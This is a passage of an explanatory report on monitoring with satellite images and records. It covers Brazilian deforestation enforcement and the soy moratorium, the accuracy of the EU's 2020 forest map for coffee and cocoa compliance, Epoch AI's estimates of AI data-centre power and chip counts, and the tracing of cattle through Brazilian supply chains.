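Brazil's government uses another satellite system, DETER, to catch people while they are still clearing forest. It began in 2004 with daily images whose pixels were 250 metres wide, much coarser than those of PRODES. DETER compares recent images of the same place and sends the coordinates of any apparent clearing to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Before DETER, Ibama relied mostly on intelligence and calls to a hotline.

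Officers who arrive early can seize or destroy the tractors as well as issue a fine, which offenders often don't pay. Once the clearing is finished, the owner has usually moved the machinery elsewhere.

The effect of these visits is hard to measure because officers go where people are clearing forest. A simple comparison therefore shows no link between enforcement and lower deforestation. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) used variation in cloud cover to get around this. DETER cannot detect clearing through cloud, so a cloudy year brings fewer alerts and fewer officers for reasons unrelated to how much forest people want to clear. The researchers controlled for rainfall and temperature, which might affect clearing directly, and for cloud in the PRODES images they used to measure deforestation.

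Across 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, a ten-percentage-point increase in cloud cover reduced the number of fines by 5.6%. More forest disappeared the following year where clouds had kept officers away. Assunção and colleagues estimated that a 50% increase in enforcement reduces clearing by about 25%. They could not tell whether clearing fell because people feared being caught or because those people had lost their machines.

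They also estimated that without any enforcement the Amazon would have lost 338,000 square kilometres in those years, almost five times the actual loss. That figure is much less certain, because even cloud covering a whole municipality never came close to ending all enforcement across the region.

### Did the clearing go elsewhere?

Heilmayr and colleagues found no rise in clearing on soy-suitable land just across the boundary in the Cerrado, where clearing should have risen most if farmers barred from clearing Amazon forest for soy had moved there. They also found no rise in the parts of the Amazon that the working group did not screen. Their method cannot rule out that clearing moved to more distant places, and Rausch and colleagues accept that some of the pressure may have shifted to the Cerrado.

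Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in clearing for uses other than soy, even though most new soy fields replaced pasture and the displaced ranchers might have cleared forest for their herds. One possible reason is that newly cleared land had lost some of its resale value, since no later owner could sell soy grown on it to the big traders. Separate agreements with meatpackers may also have discouraged ranchers from clearing forest.

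The third possibility was that soy farmers cleared forest on their own farms for other uses, which the moratorium allowed. Again, the researchers found no significant increase compared with the Cerrado. But the evidence is weak for farms already growing soy in 2000. The sample of these farms was so small that the study could have missed an increase of almost one percentage point a year, more than the moratorium's entire estimated effect.

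### The complaint that the rule exceeds the law

The Forest Code lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property with a permit. The moratorium penalised soy grown on any clearing above the size limit, even if the clearing was legal. Two farmers' associations, Aprosoja and Famato, told Dialogue Earth that the moratorium restricted production and limited the state's ability to set its own rules on deforestation.

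Defenders reply that few farmers lost anything they were entitled to. According to Rajão and colleagues, the traders' association Abiove found that 97% of the clearing on blocked properties had no permit. Rausch and colleagues calculate that soy farmers could have expanded by 1.7 million hectares on land they had already cleared, and they found no sign that the moratorium lowered the prices farmers received. WWF-Switzerland funded their research, and WWF's Brazilian branch belonged to the working group and took part in the court case over the moratorium.

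Estimates of what farmers stood to lose also differ. Rausch and colleagues estimated that soy farms could still legally clear about 60,000 hectares of forest, while Rajão and colleagues found 835,000 hectares that might qualify for a permit. Even if the smaller figure is right, some farmers obeyed the law and still lost their main buyers. Their objection is about who should make the rules, and statistics on illegal clearing don't address it.

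### How the agreement came apart

In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law removing tax breaks from companies that applied stricter environmental standards than the law required. In 2025 Brazil's antitrust agency took up allegations that the traders had acted as a cartel by jointly carrying out the agreement.

The tax law took effect in January 2026, and Abiove withdrew from the moratorium the same month. Abiove's members include Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus and China's COFCO. The group said individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks, but by July none was still listed as a signatory, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

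On 12 August Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalising companies for joining it were legal, according to *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026). *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e* (Folhapress, 2026) reports that the court also ended the pending cases, including the one at the antitrust agency. Traders may therefore revive the agreement, but they would lose their tax breaks. On 30 November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as abandoned.

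Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the moratorium will lead to an extra 1.4 million hectares of clearing over ten years, plus or minus about 0.7 million. The forecast is based on the effect that Heilmayr and colleagues measured for 2006 to 2016, so it will be wrong if the moratorium's influence changed after that. Rausch and colleagues suggest that the government publish a list of properties with no clearing since 2008 as a replacement, which a 2023 decree already allows it to do.

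### Could chip suppliers refuse in the same way?

Gibbs and colleagues credit the moratorium's success partly to the small number of soy buyers. If the main traders turned a farmer away, he or she had few other places to sell. The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, including those of Nvidia's main rivals. A data centre that could not get chips from these two companies would struggle to find equally good ones.

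But these companies may not know who ends up with the chips. TSMC delivers to chip designers, not to data centres. Nvidia often sells through intermediaries, who are closer to the final customer but much more numerous. A buyer refused by one reseller can try another, much as blocked farmers turned to smaller traders.

A supplier's refusal to sell also has less force once the customer has the chips. Soy farmers need a buyer for every harvest, so the traders could penalise a farmer for the same clearing year after year. A chip, however, keeps working for years after it has been paid for. The supplier can still withhold repairs, software support and the next generation of chips, which would hurt a large cloud company but not a shell company set up for a single purchase. Blocking a chip customer is also harder than blocking a farm, which cannot move, because the customer can register a new company.

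The soy traders also had stronger commercial reasons to refuse than Nvidia does. Their customers were threatening to leave, and the traders could buy elsewhere because at least 9.7 million hectares of previously cleared land were available for soy. Few chip buyers are likely to boycott Nvidia over where its other customers send their servers. Refusing a doubtful customer costs a chip seller little when chips are scarce, because someone else will buy them, but it means a lost sale when chips are plentiful. Nvidia does check some customers, including the Singapore company Megaspeed, but its strongest incentive to do so is probably the risk of penalties under export law.

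A legal duty would also be more stable than a voluntary pact. Competing chip companies that agreed to blacklist a customer could face cartel allegations, as the soy traders did, and any of them could leave when the agreement became expensive. If the law required all of them to refuse the customer, none would lose the sale to a law-abiding rival.

Even then, suppliers would need to know whom to refuse. The soy traders had free government maps of every large clearing and a public registry of farm boundaries, but their threat to refuse soy made no measurable difference on land without screening or registration. No public map shows where AI chips go after they leave the factory.

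## The European forest map for 2020: how satellite checks go wrong

The soy traders could rely on satellite maps because a soy field looks nothing like a forest. Coffee, cocoa and rubber are harder to check because they come from trees, which often grow under taller ones. An importer of these crops needs a baseline map (a map of conditions at the cut-off date) that distinguishes forests from farms full of trees. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, made a free map of the world's forests as they were in 2020 to help companies carry out the checks the EU regulation requires.

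### How the JRC made the map

The JRC combined 35 existing datasets, most of them from satellites, into a map whose ten-metre pixels are each marked as forest or not. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *GFC2020*. They first merged several maps of tree cover to find everywhere that might be forest, and added places where fire or logging had temporarily removed the trees. These areas came to about 5.1 billion hectares. They then subtracted 578 million hectares where the trees were too short to count as forest or stood on land with another use, such as farms and towns. Finally, they removed patches smaller than half a hectare and filled gaps of that size inside larger forests.

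The map wrongly shows many farms as forest because the subtraction step misses them. To remove a shaded coffee farm from the forest area, the researchers need data showing where it is, but global data on coffee, cocoa and rubber are scarce. Their layer for agroforestry (crops grown among trees) removed only 2.45 million hectares worldwide, which they accept is far too little. The last step also relabels a coffee plot of less than half a hectare as forest if forest surrounds it, even if the earlier steps identified the plot correctly.

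The JRC calls the map non-mandatory, non-exclusive and not legally binding, terms that Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Global Forest Maps for the Year 2020 to Support the EU Regulation*. Companies and inspectors may use another map or none. Whether a plot falls inside or outside the mapped forest does not by itself determine whether it complies with the regulation.

This freedom lets an importer choose a better local map, but an inspector using a different map may reach the opposite conclusion about the same plot. Melvin Lippe of Germany's Thünen Institute raised this problem in Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025). The institute's *Global Forest Maps Compared* reports that only eight of the 21 global datasets it examined were suitable for checking compliance. Only two fully matched the EU's thresholds for tree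 height, canopy cover and area.

#### Three versions of the same year

The JRC issued the first version of the map in December 2023. Users complained that it marked towns and crops grown under shade as forest, so the second version, a year later, used new data on tree height and land use. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions against its own reference points and found that the error rate fell from 43% to 10%.

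The improvement was uneven. The area of tree crops that the JRC map marked as forest shrank by 53% in Brazil but by only 12% in Colombia, where many coffee farms are small and shaded.

The third version is dated 28 November 2025. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version is more accurate and that its total forest area closely matches the estimate of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The second version's total was 9.5% higher than the estimate. A correct total is only weak evidence about any one farm, though, because a map can mark a coffee farm as forest, miss a real forest elsewhere, and still get the total right.

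### How often the map is wrong

To test the second version of the map, experts looked at sharp images of 21,752 places around the world and decided whether each was forest. The map matched their judgments about 91% of the time. Of the land it marked as forest, 18% was not forest, which can cause false alarms about deforestation. It also left out 8.2% of the real forest, which can cause deforestation to be missed. The share of land wrongly marked as forest was highest in Africa, at 24.6%, and lowest in Asia, at 12.5%. The share of real forest left out ranged from 2.6% in Russia to 25% in Oceania.

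The chance that a compliant farm will raise a false alarm depends on how much non-forest land the map shows as forest. The published figures imply that this share is about 9% worldwide, and it should not be confused with the 18% figure. The risk is higher for farms with trees. The map showed forest at about 20% of the test points where experts saw trees in agricultural use.

Bourgoin and colleagues regard misses as the more serious error for importers. An importer can investigate a false alarm but has little reason to look when there is no alarm. But the chance to investigate does not help a farmer if the importer responds to a false alarm by dropping them.

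### Why farms look like forests

An optical satellite records the top of the canopy. Where shade trees cover more than half the ground, the coffee or cocoa below has little effect on the image, and the plot looks like a forest that has lost some of its trees. Rubber is confused with forest because the crop is itself a tall tree.

The legal definition makes the task harder because it depends on land use. A eucalyptus plantation grown for timber counts as forest but a rubber plantation does not, although both may be evenly spaced rows of trees.

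Bourgoin and colleagues compared the second version with separate maps of individual crops. Only 0.32% of South America's soy area appeared as forest, compared with 6% of the cocoa area in Ivory Coast and Ghana, 7% of the world's oil palm and 31% of the rubber in the main growing areas they examined. The figures for the tree crops cover only land that the crop maps identified with at least 90% probability. The overlap increased when they included less certain land.

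These errors mainly affect small farmers, who grow about 90% of the world's coffee on plots of less than four hectares, according to the European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2025). Lippe's team looked at 600 coffee plots of one to five hectares in Mexico. Many had been there for decades, yet three-quarters appeared non-compliant on the maps. CIFOR-ICRAF, a forestry research organisation, reports that in one Indonesian study a coffee, cocoa or rubber garden with mixed trees had a two-thirds chance of appearing as forest.

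Lippe told Mongabay that large companies might avoid small farmers for fear of such errors, which he called "perverse". This would also favour growers who had cut down their shade trees, because coffee in full sun is easier to recognise as a farm. A farmer who loses a buyer this way may not know what to contest. Of the Honduran coffee growers surveyed, 29% knew nothing about the EU regulation, according to *EUDR* (2025), a presentation by the Committee on Sustainability Assessment (COSA) and its research partners.

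### Several tools on the same plots

The Honduran survey was part of a study in which COSA and the research group AidData ran six commercial and public deforestation-detection tools on the same coffee plots. Patterson (2026) reports in *Compliance in every cup?* that all six agreed that more than 80% of the sites had no deforestation. On each of the remaining sites, just under 20%, at least one tool reported deforestation, but never all six.

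The researchers had better evidence than any importer could afford for routine checks, including drone flights and satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels. The people reviewing the images still could not always tell whether someone had cleared a forest. They concluded that most cases of tree loss were not deforestation. This fits the growers' answers, since about 96% said their coffee area had not changed since the start of 2021.

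Small errors in plot boundaries made little difference to the results, so an ordinary phone is probably good enough for recording the boundaries. Drawing a fixed four-hectare area around a single point was much worse and noticeably increased the number of flags. Half the growers had less than 1.74 hectares of coffee, so most of the area drawn for them would be other land.

The mapping company Space Intelligence compared its own forest map with two public ones on 541 Brazilian coffee fields. One was the second version of the JRC map. The other was MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-cover map with 30-metre pixels that was not designed for the EU rule. Space Intelligence's *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR Compliance at Farm Level* gives these error rates:

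| Map | Non-compliant fields passed (misses) | Compliant fields flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Space Intelligence | 0% | 3% |
| JRC, version 2 | 1% | 14% |
| MapBiomas | 65% | 12% |

The company's map and MapBiomas therefore disagreed on 65% of the non-compliant fields. Space Intelligence sells its maps and designed the test, so its low error rates need independent confirmation. The test was also easy, because the fields were large and unshaded, and the sample included only those that analysts could classify with confidence. All three maps would probably do worse on shaded coffee.

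### What a flag is worth

In the earlier example, 1% of farms had broken the rule and about 15% of the flags were right. If violations were twice as common, 20 of 1,000 plots would have been cleared after the cut-off date. The same check would catch 90% of those plots, or 18, and wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, or 49. About 27% of its flags (18 of 67) would then be right.

An importer that dropped every flagged plot would cut off 49 compliant farmers to exclude 18 violators, and would still buy from the two violators that the check missed. But the flags can help importers decide which plots to investigate, because a flagged plot is about 13 times as likely to be in breach as one picked at random.

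In some places violations are much rarer than in this example. Space Intelligence estimates, with high uncertainty, that only about 1,300 of Brazil's two million hectares of coffee are on land deforested since the cut-off date. If the same proportion of plots were in breach, 1,000 plots would include fewer than one in breach on average. At the false-alarm rate the company measured, the JRC map would flag about 140 compliant plots.

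A second check can make a flag much more reliable. Suppose the importer in the illustrative case runs another check, with the same error rates, on the 67 flagged plots. It would flag about 16 of the 18 violating plots but only two or three of the 49 compliant ones, so about 87% of the remaining flags would be correct.

That calculation works only if the errors in the two checks are unrelated. A second forest map may have the same errors as the first, because many maps are based on the same satellite images and all are prone to error where crops grow under shade trees. *Natural forests of the world*, which presents a different baseline map for 2020, also reports confusion between natural forest and shaded cocoa in West Africa. A good inquiry therefore uses other kinds of evidence.

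### How to resolve a flag

The first step is to check that the coordinates are right. In 2025 the European Forest Institute organised trial checks of four coffee shipments by Belgian and French authorities. Simple tests of the plot data found duplicated plots, overlapping boundaries and outlines with stray spikes. Correcting such an error may remove the flag without further work.

The next step is to examine older images of the plot, because many are free. A sudden loss of canopy after decades without disturbance suggests clearing, while repeated small losses followed by regrowth suggest a farmer pruning and replanting. In *Harnessing earth observation data to verify deforestation-free risk compliance under the EUDR*, Lippe, Freitas Beyer and Köthke (2025) used images from 1990 to 2024 to trace the history of smallholder coffee areas in southern Mexico. They checked their findings through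 field visits, drone flights and interviews at 40 sites.

If the free images are too coarse, the importer can buy ones sharp enough to show individual trees. But there may be no old image of a particular farm, and the importer may have to pay to have a satellite pointed at the farm for a new one. Laser measurements from a drone can pick out single coffee plants, though COSA considers them too expensive for large-scale use.

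The importer should also ask the supplier for an explanation. In the trial, 10 of the 15 Honduran plots were missing from the national coffee map. One plot appeared as coffee on a 2018 land-use map and as forest on the 2024 one. The maps could not establish whether the land was already a coffee farm, so the authorities asked the importer for other evidence that it was. Useful evidence can include farm records, land documents, certification audits, and photographs with a date and location that show the age of the coffee trees.

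However, a land title may be forged, and many farmers who occupy their land legally have no title. The authorities wanted evidence that the importer had checked its documents, not just collected them.

A field visit comes last because it takes the most work. On a trip to Vietnam, three Space Intelligence employees and local experts aimed to see about ten farms a day for six days, but many farmers were unavailable because it was the peak of the coffee harvest. Visitors can look under the canopy, but they arrive years after the cut-off date, so they still have to work out what was there before.

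If the inquiry confirms a breach, the importer needs to stop buying coffee from the plot, not just delete the plot from a database. One of the authorities in the trial asked how the importer made sure that the buying had stopped. If the flag was wrong, the farmer needs a way to have it corrected. Space Intelligence lets suppliers appeal, and its analysts then review the plot in sharper images.

### Why old clearings can still be checked

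Land is unusually easy to investigate after the fact. A clearing that becomes a farm stays visible for as long as someone works the land, and an abandoned one takes years to grow back. Images from before the clearing also survive, so an inspector in 2027 can compare a plot in 2019 with the same plot in 2021, even if nobody suspected the farmer at the time. The University of Maryland's record of global forest loss starts in 2000, two decades before the EU's cut-off date.

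Researchers can also reanalyze old images with better methods, as the JRC did when it mapped the same year three times. Bourgoin and colleagues recommend using later images to interpret earlier ones. For example, if fire destroyed a forest in late 2020, researchers would need pictures from the following years to see whether the trees grew back or a farmer planted crops.

Satellite archives work best for large, lasting changes that are visible from above. They do not show, for example, coffee planted beneath an intact canopy or a field hidden by cloud at the crucial time. They can show the construction of a data centre, but estimates of the computing capacity inside have their own errors.

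## Satellite surveys of AI data centres

Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images to count the cooling equipment outside data centres. From this it estimates how much power a site's computers can draw, and then how many AI chips the site may hold. The method works because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

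### Finding a site and recognising it

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers usually first hear of sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. Often they learn only the town or county, so they search free satellite images of the area for newly cleared land. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing there and bought sharper images, which showed buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

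A warehouse or factory can be just as big, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, which mostly burn diesel, stand in a row along the building. The substation, where power arrives from the grid, looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables in the United States, but in China it is often inside its own building. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

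Permits provide some of the information missing from satellite images. American builders normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Operators often choose enough generators to run the whole site at its peak. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand, so the researchers compare it with other evidence.

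### From fans to chips

To turn a count of fans into a power figure, Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that the heat a unit can remove depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The first formula is:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

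One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling, which for a tower is 4,396 watts. That flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

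This match confirms the cooling capacity but not the power the computers draw. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Google may have installed more cooling than its servers need, in which case counting towers alone would overstate the servers' power.

The second formula converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

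The two overheads cover the rest of each server, such as its memory and ordinary processors, and the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for many servers. If a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each, each chip accounts for 1,740 watts with overheads, so the building has room for about 57,000 chips. If each chip performs like 2.5 Nvidia H100s, the building holds roughly 144,000 H100-equivalents.

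When a company hasn't disclosed which chips it uses, the researchers infer the type from the date the building opened and from estimates of which chips its owner had by then, allowing about three months between sale and installation. This inference can change the result more than the cooling model does. The first and third buildings at Omaha both have 79 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, has 111,000. The estimate for the third is higher because Epoch AI assumes that building has newer Google chips.

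### How far off the estimates are

The product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. But Epoch AI also used the reference data to tune the model, so errors might be larger at new sites.

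Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. At 1,740 watts per chip, the difference between 100 and 140 megawatts is about 23,000 chips, so a customer could send several thousand chips elsewhere without making the estimate look wrong.

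Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers applied their model for evaporative cooling towers to a building and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts. That was unrealistic for a building of its size, and they later learned that the cooling units were air-cooled condensers. An error that only doubled the estimate for a small building would have been harder to notice.

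The model doesn't work for buildings with no obvious fans outside to count. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including company reports and its own models. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

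### How much of the world's compute the survey covers

When Epoch AI's database opened, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported coverage of about 27% in July 2026. Coverage rose to 44% in September, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates the world total from chip sales, so an error in the sales figures would change the percentage even if every site estimate were right.

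The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritises large ones. It accepts that the many data centres under 100 megawatts, some of them too small to attract notice, could together hold a significant amount of compute.

### Company announcements compared with images

Satellite images are more reliable for checking whether a building exists than for estimating what it contains. The Federation of American Scientists checked company announcements against images of a data centre that Khazna is developing in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on the site, which would have 20 halls of five megawatts each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows disturbed earth inside the site's outline, so work had begun as Khazna said.

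On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the eastern end still had no steel over it in late August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase.

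This kind of check could help an export official. If an exporter had declared in summer 2025 that its chips were already running at Ajman, the images would have shown that the site had no finished building.

Schedules are also a weak point in Epoch AI's forecasts, which rely partly on dates in permit applications. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass one gigawatt of total power the following May. A year later, its database listed the site at 676 megawatts of IT power. Even with the higher multiplier of 1.4, that implies less than 950 megawatts in total.

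#### Substations and turbines in Memphis

At xAI's Colossus site, the Federation used both images and records from the local utility. The utility's published map listed one substation with a capacity of 8 megawatts and a second, still planned, with 150. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matched the utility's announcement that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts and that a substation was being built to supply it. Without the utility's figures, the third substation's size would have been much weaker evidence of its capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for the site, based on cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the planned supply was 300.

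Counting gas turbines gave a clearer result. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The turbine limit was easy to check because it applied to large machines that stand outdoors. Inspectors could not check a limit on the number of chips in the same way.

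### A test in Inner Mongolia

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where permits are often public. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, was harder to assess. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings.

They excluded the northern zone because its buildings had few or no cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so buildings with so little cooling probably hold few of them. An estimate of the site's compute based on floor area would have wrongly included these buildings. Four buildings with dense cooling remained, and the model estimated their combined IT power at 286 megawatts.

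The researchers also looked for signs that the buildings were in use, and found them at three of the four. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which can appear when the blades are moving because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments.

The next steps rely on other evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces the capacity to about 76% of its full value, because that is the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding development zone. This leaves 216 megawatts for the four buildings, including 170 for the three in operation. The figure is wrong if Huawei fills a larger or smaller share of its racks than its neighbours do.

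Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. They arrived at a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They consider this plausible because it would have used about 11% of the 910Cs sold. But they had used the same sales estimates to choose the chip types, so the comparison can only rule out an absurd total.

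The estimate is still precise enough for a broad comparison. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre they know of. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers that percentage to about 5.5%. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. But the estimate is too imprecise to show whether Huawei had installed 80,000 or 120,000 chips.

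### The case against relying on images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they thought it difficult to tell from the images how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they consume. The Federation replies that images can still verify construction and give a rough idea of capacity.

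Epoch AI's results support the Federation on power capacity, although Epoch AI says that average power use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. Heim and Pilz also remain largely right about chips, because the cooling equipment does not reveal the type of chip, and Epoch AI cannot calculate the number of chips without assuming a type.

Infrared images might better show whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. Commercial satellites can already record heat in 3.5-metre pixels. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes such an image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas.

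Heat alone would not distinguish AI data centres from Bitcoin mines, which also produce heat around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

### Data centres compared with farms

Much of this work resembles forest monitoring. The first sign of a new data centre is often a patch of cleared land, which analysts then track through dated images from some of the same satellites that forest monitors use. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses Sentinel-2 to measure the vegetation that builders removed. Analysts in both fields need documents to interpret what they see, and Epoch AI uses permits and sales figures.

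The main difference is that satellite images can often show the clearing that the EU regulation penalises, but an image of a data centre does not show which chips are inside, who controls them or what they do. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger contains Huawei chips because Huawei owns it, but smuggled Nvidia chips with the same power draw would need the same cooling, so the cooling equipment would not distinguish them. Knowing who owns a building also doesn't establish who uses the chips. Epoch AI labels its guess about who uses Google's own site in Omaha "speculative".

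Satellite images are more useful when the owner has declared what is inside a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using images to look for major discrepancies at declared sites without entering the buildings. Suppose a company declares that a building with enough cooling for 20 megawatts holds 50,000 chips, each drawing 1,740 watts. The chips would need 87 megawatts, so most of them must be switched off or somewhere else. This check would expose only large false declarations.

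Undeclared sites are a harder problem because Epoch AI usually needs a tip to find one. The Federation considers optical images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, partly because the buildings can look generic. A recent sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, so searching a whole country is expensive. Baker and colleagues still think images could help find hidden sites, especially if inspectors can visit suspicious ones.

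Epoch AI also has far less evidence for testing its estimates. Researchers checked the European forest map at more than 21,000 places, but Epoch AI has true cooling capacities for only two sites.

Documents are scarcest in some of the countries that outside governments most want to check. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that China's biggest data-centre tenant files no annual report with US regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database were Chinese, a gap that Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Some records do exist, such as a local government notice about the fourth building at Horinger, which helped the researchers estimate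 when the building would open.

Old satellite images don't show chips going in or out of a data centre. If the owner moved half the chips to another country, later images would still show the cooling towers.

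## Cattle in the Brazilian Amazon: goods that move between farms

Like chips, cattle can leave a site without changing how it looks from above. Soy grows in one field, so a trader who identifies that field knows the crop's origin. A steer may be born on one ranch, raised on another and fattened on a third, but the slaughterhouse normally checks only the last. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues report in *Brazil’s cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation on indirect and unlisted* that the average animal passes through three farms before slaughter. Cattle also affect the forest more than soy does, since pasture covers up to 80% of the cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon.

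Suppose a ranch clears 60 hectares of forest in 2015 and sells 30 calves to a second ranch that has cleared nothing. The second ranch buys 170 more calves from farms with no clearing, fattens all 200 together and sells 40 to a slaughterhouse. The slaughterhouse compares the second ranch's boundaries with a map of clearings and finds no overlap. Anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 40 animals could be from the cleared land, and the paperwork does not show how many.

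### Three records that do not join up

The Rural Environmental Registry (CAR), which the soy traders also used, is a database of declared property boundaries kept by state and federal authorities. It contains no information about the animals on a ranch.

Federal law requires ranchers to register an animal transit permit, or GTA, before they move cattle to another farm or to slaughter, and each state's animal health agency keeps the records. A permit gives the origin, destination and purpose of the move, and the number, sex and age of the animals, but it does not identify individual animals. Permits exist mainly to help officials contain disease, and for that it is usually enough to know where a batch went.

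The slaughterhouse controls the third record, its list of purchases, which gives the date of each sale and the ranch that sold the animals. It also receives the permit for the animals' last journey. The permits for earlier journeys could lead back towards the ranch where an animal was born, but indirect suppliers (those further back in the chain) do not have to show the slaughterhouse these permits.

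Joining the records is difficult even for someone who has all of them. Pará, the state with Brazil's second-largest herd, requires permits to include the ranch's CAR number, but its animal health agency reported that only 20% did. Without it, researchers have to match farm and owner names, which fails when someone misspells a name or rents the land. Gibbs and colleagues found about 255,000 properties in four million permits from Pará and Mato Grosso and could map only 94,571 of them. They located 64% of the direct suppliers but only 38% of the indirect ones.

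Access has also become harder since Brazil passed a data protection law in 2018. According to O Eco's *MPF começa a multar frigoríficos que descumprem normas do TAC da Carne*, two of the five states in the prosecutors' first joint round of audits did not release their transit and registry data. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Cadastro Ambiental e Guia de Trânsito podem rastrear origem do gado* that a coalition of Brazilian environmental and farming groups was still arguing in September 2026 that officials should cross-check the CAR and the permits.

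### The agreements of 2009

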